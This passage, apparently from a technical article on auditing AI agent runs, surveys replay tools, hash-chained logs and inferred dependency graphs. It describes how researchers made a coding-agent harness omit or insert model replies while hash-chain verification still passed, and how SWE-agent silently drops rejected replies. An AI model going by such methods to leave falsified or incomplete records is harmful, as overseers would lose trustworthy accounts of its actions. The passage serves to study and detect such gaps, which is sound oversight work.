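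Software that replays agent runs already works this way. *AgentRewind* (2026) stores the full request and response of every model call and returns the stored response when it restores an earlier part of a run. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a similar replay mode, which returned every model response from the record in all ten scenarios. But only two of ten runs with tools finished, because the system didn't return stored responses for the tools. Saving a summary call without its input would leave the record similarly incomplete.

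### Changes that never reach the log

Chained records prove nothing about a change that the harness didn't record. Shah and Kathrotia explicitly exclude a compromised harness from their design, and an ordinary bug can also leave a change out of the record.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left one of the model's replies out of the record, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

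They also found a real omission in SWE-agent, without altering anything. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records had gaps caused by these rejections or by calls with an invalid argument, and nothing in the records revealed the gaps.

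Dai and colleagues kept a second record, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. By comparing it with the harness's own record, they detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The same comparison could test whether transformation records are complete. The hash of every tool result in a captured request should match either a raw result or the output of a recorded transformation. If it matches neither, the harness changed that result without recording the change.

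*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a general argument for this second record. If the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it's false, no sound rule can decide the claim from those records. Suppose a log contains the complete tool result and the wrong answer, but neither the request nor any transformation record. The log fits both a history in which the model overlooked the line and one in which the harness cut it. Signing the log wouldn't show which happened. Under the paper's rule, the auditor should return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the missing record.

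This second record cannot show server-side clearing, because the clearing happens later. The harness could write an entry based on the provider's report, but it would have to mark the output hash as unknown.

### AgentTrails: inferring the links afterwards

Most existing logs have no transformation records. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to reconstruct, after the run, how an agent's steps depend on each other. Its prototype needs no change to the harness.

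AgentTrails collects identifiers, file names, web addresses and similar strings from each tool result. If a later tool call uses one of them in its arguments, the program draws a link from the result to the call. Weaker similarities, such as a shared search term, count only as candidate links. A language model may then propose corrections to the graph, and the program rejects any that break the order of events or refer to steps that don't exist. AgentTrails keeps the exact matches, candidates and model corrections separate, so a reader can judge how strong each link is.

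In one example, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log listed the tool calls in order, while the graph showed that the agent calculated one constant from several independent quantities and used it in two later calculations. An investigator could use such a graph to find every step that depended on a wrong value.

But the links connect tool results to later calls and leave out the context in between. Suppose the 60,000-character result contains the path `reports/2025.csv` at byte 30,000, and the agent later opens that file. If the log holds the full result, AgentTrails can draw an exact link between the two. The transformation record shows that the harness removed the path before the model saw the result, so the agent must have got it from somewhere else, perhaps the user's first message. AgentTrails can also miss real influence, because a model can act on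 a warning in a tool result without repeating any of its words.

In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues call a link "instrumented" if the software recorded it during the run and "inferred" if a person or model worked it out later. They advise against combining the two in a single accuracy figure. A transformation record is instrumented, while the links AgentTrails draws between results and later calls are inferred, even when they are exact matches.

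It isn't clear yet how often the inferred links are right. Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten traces by hand, and describe the first results as promising but give no accuracy figure. The method can still provide useful clues for old logs. If an agent's call contains a long identifier that appears in only one tool result, the model very probably received that part of the result, even if the harness changed or removed the rest.
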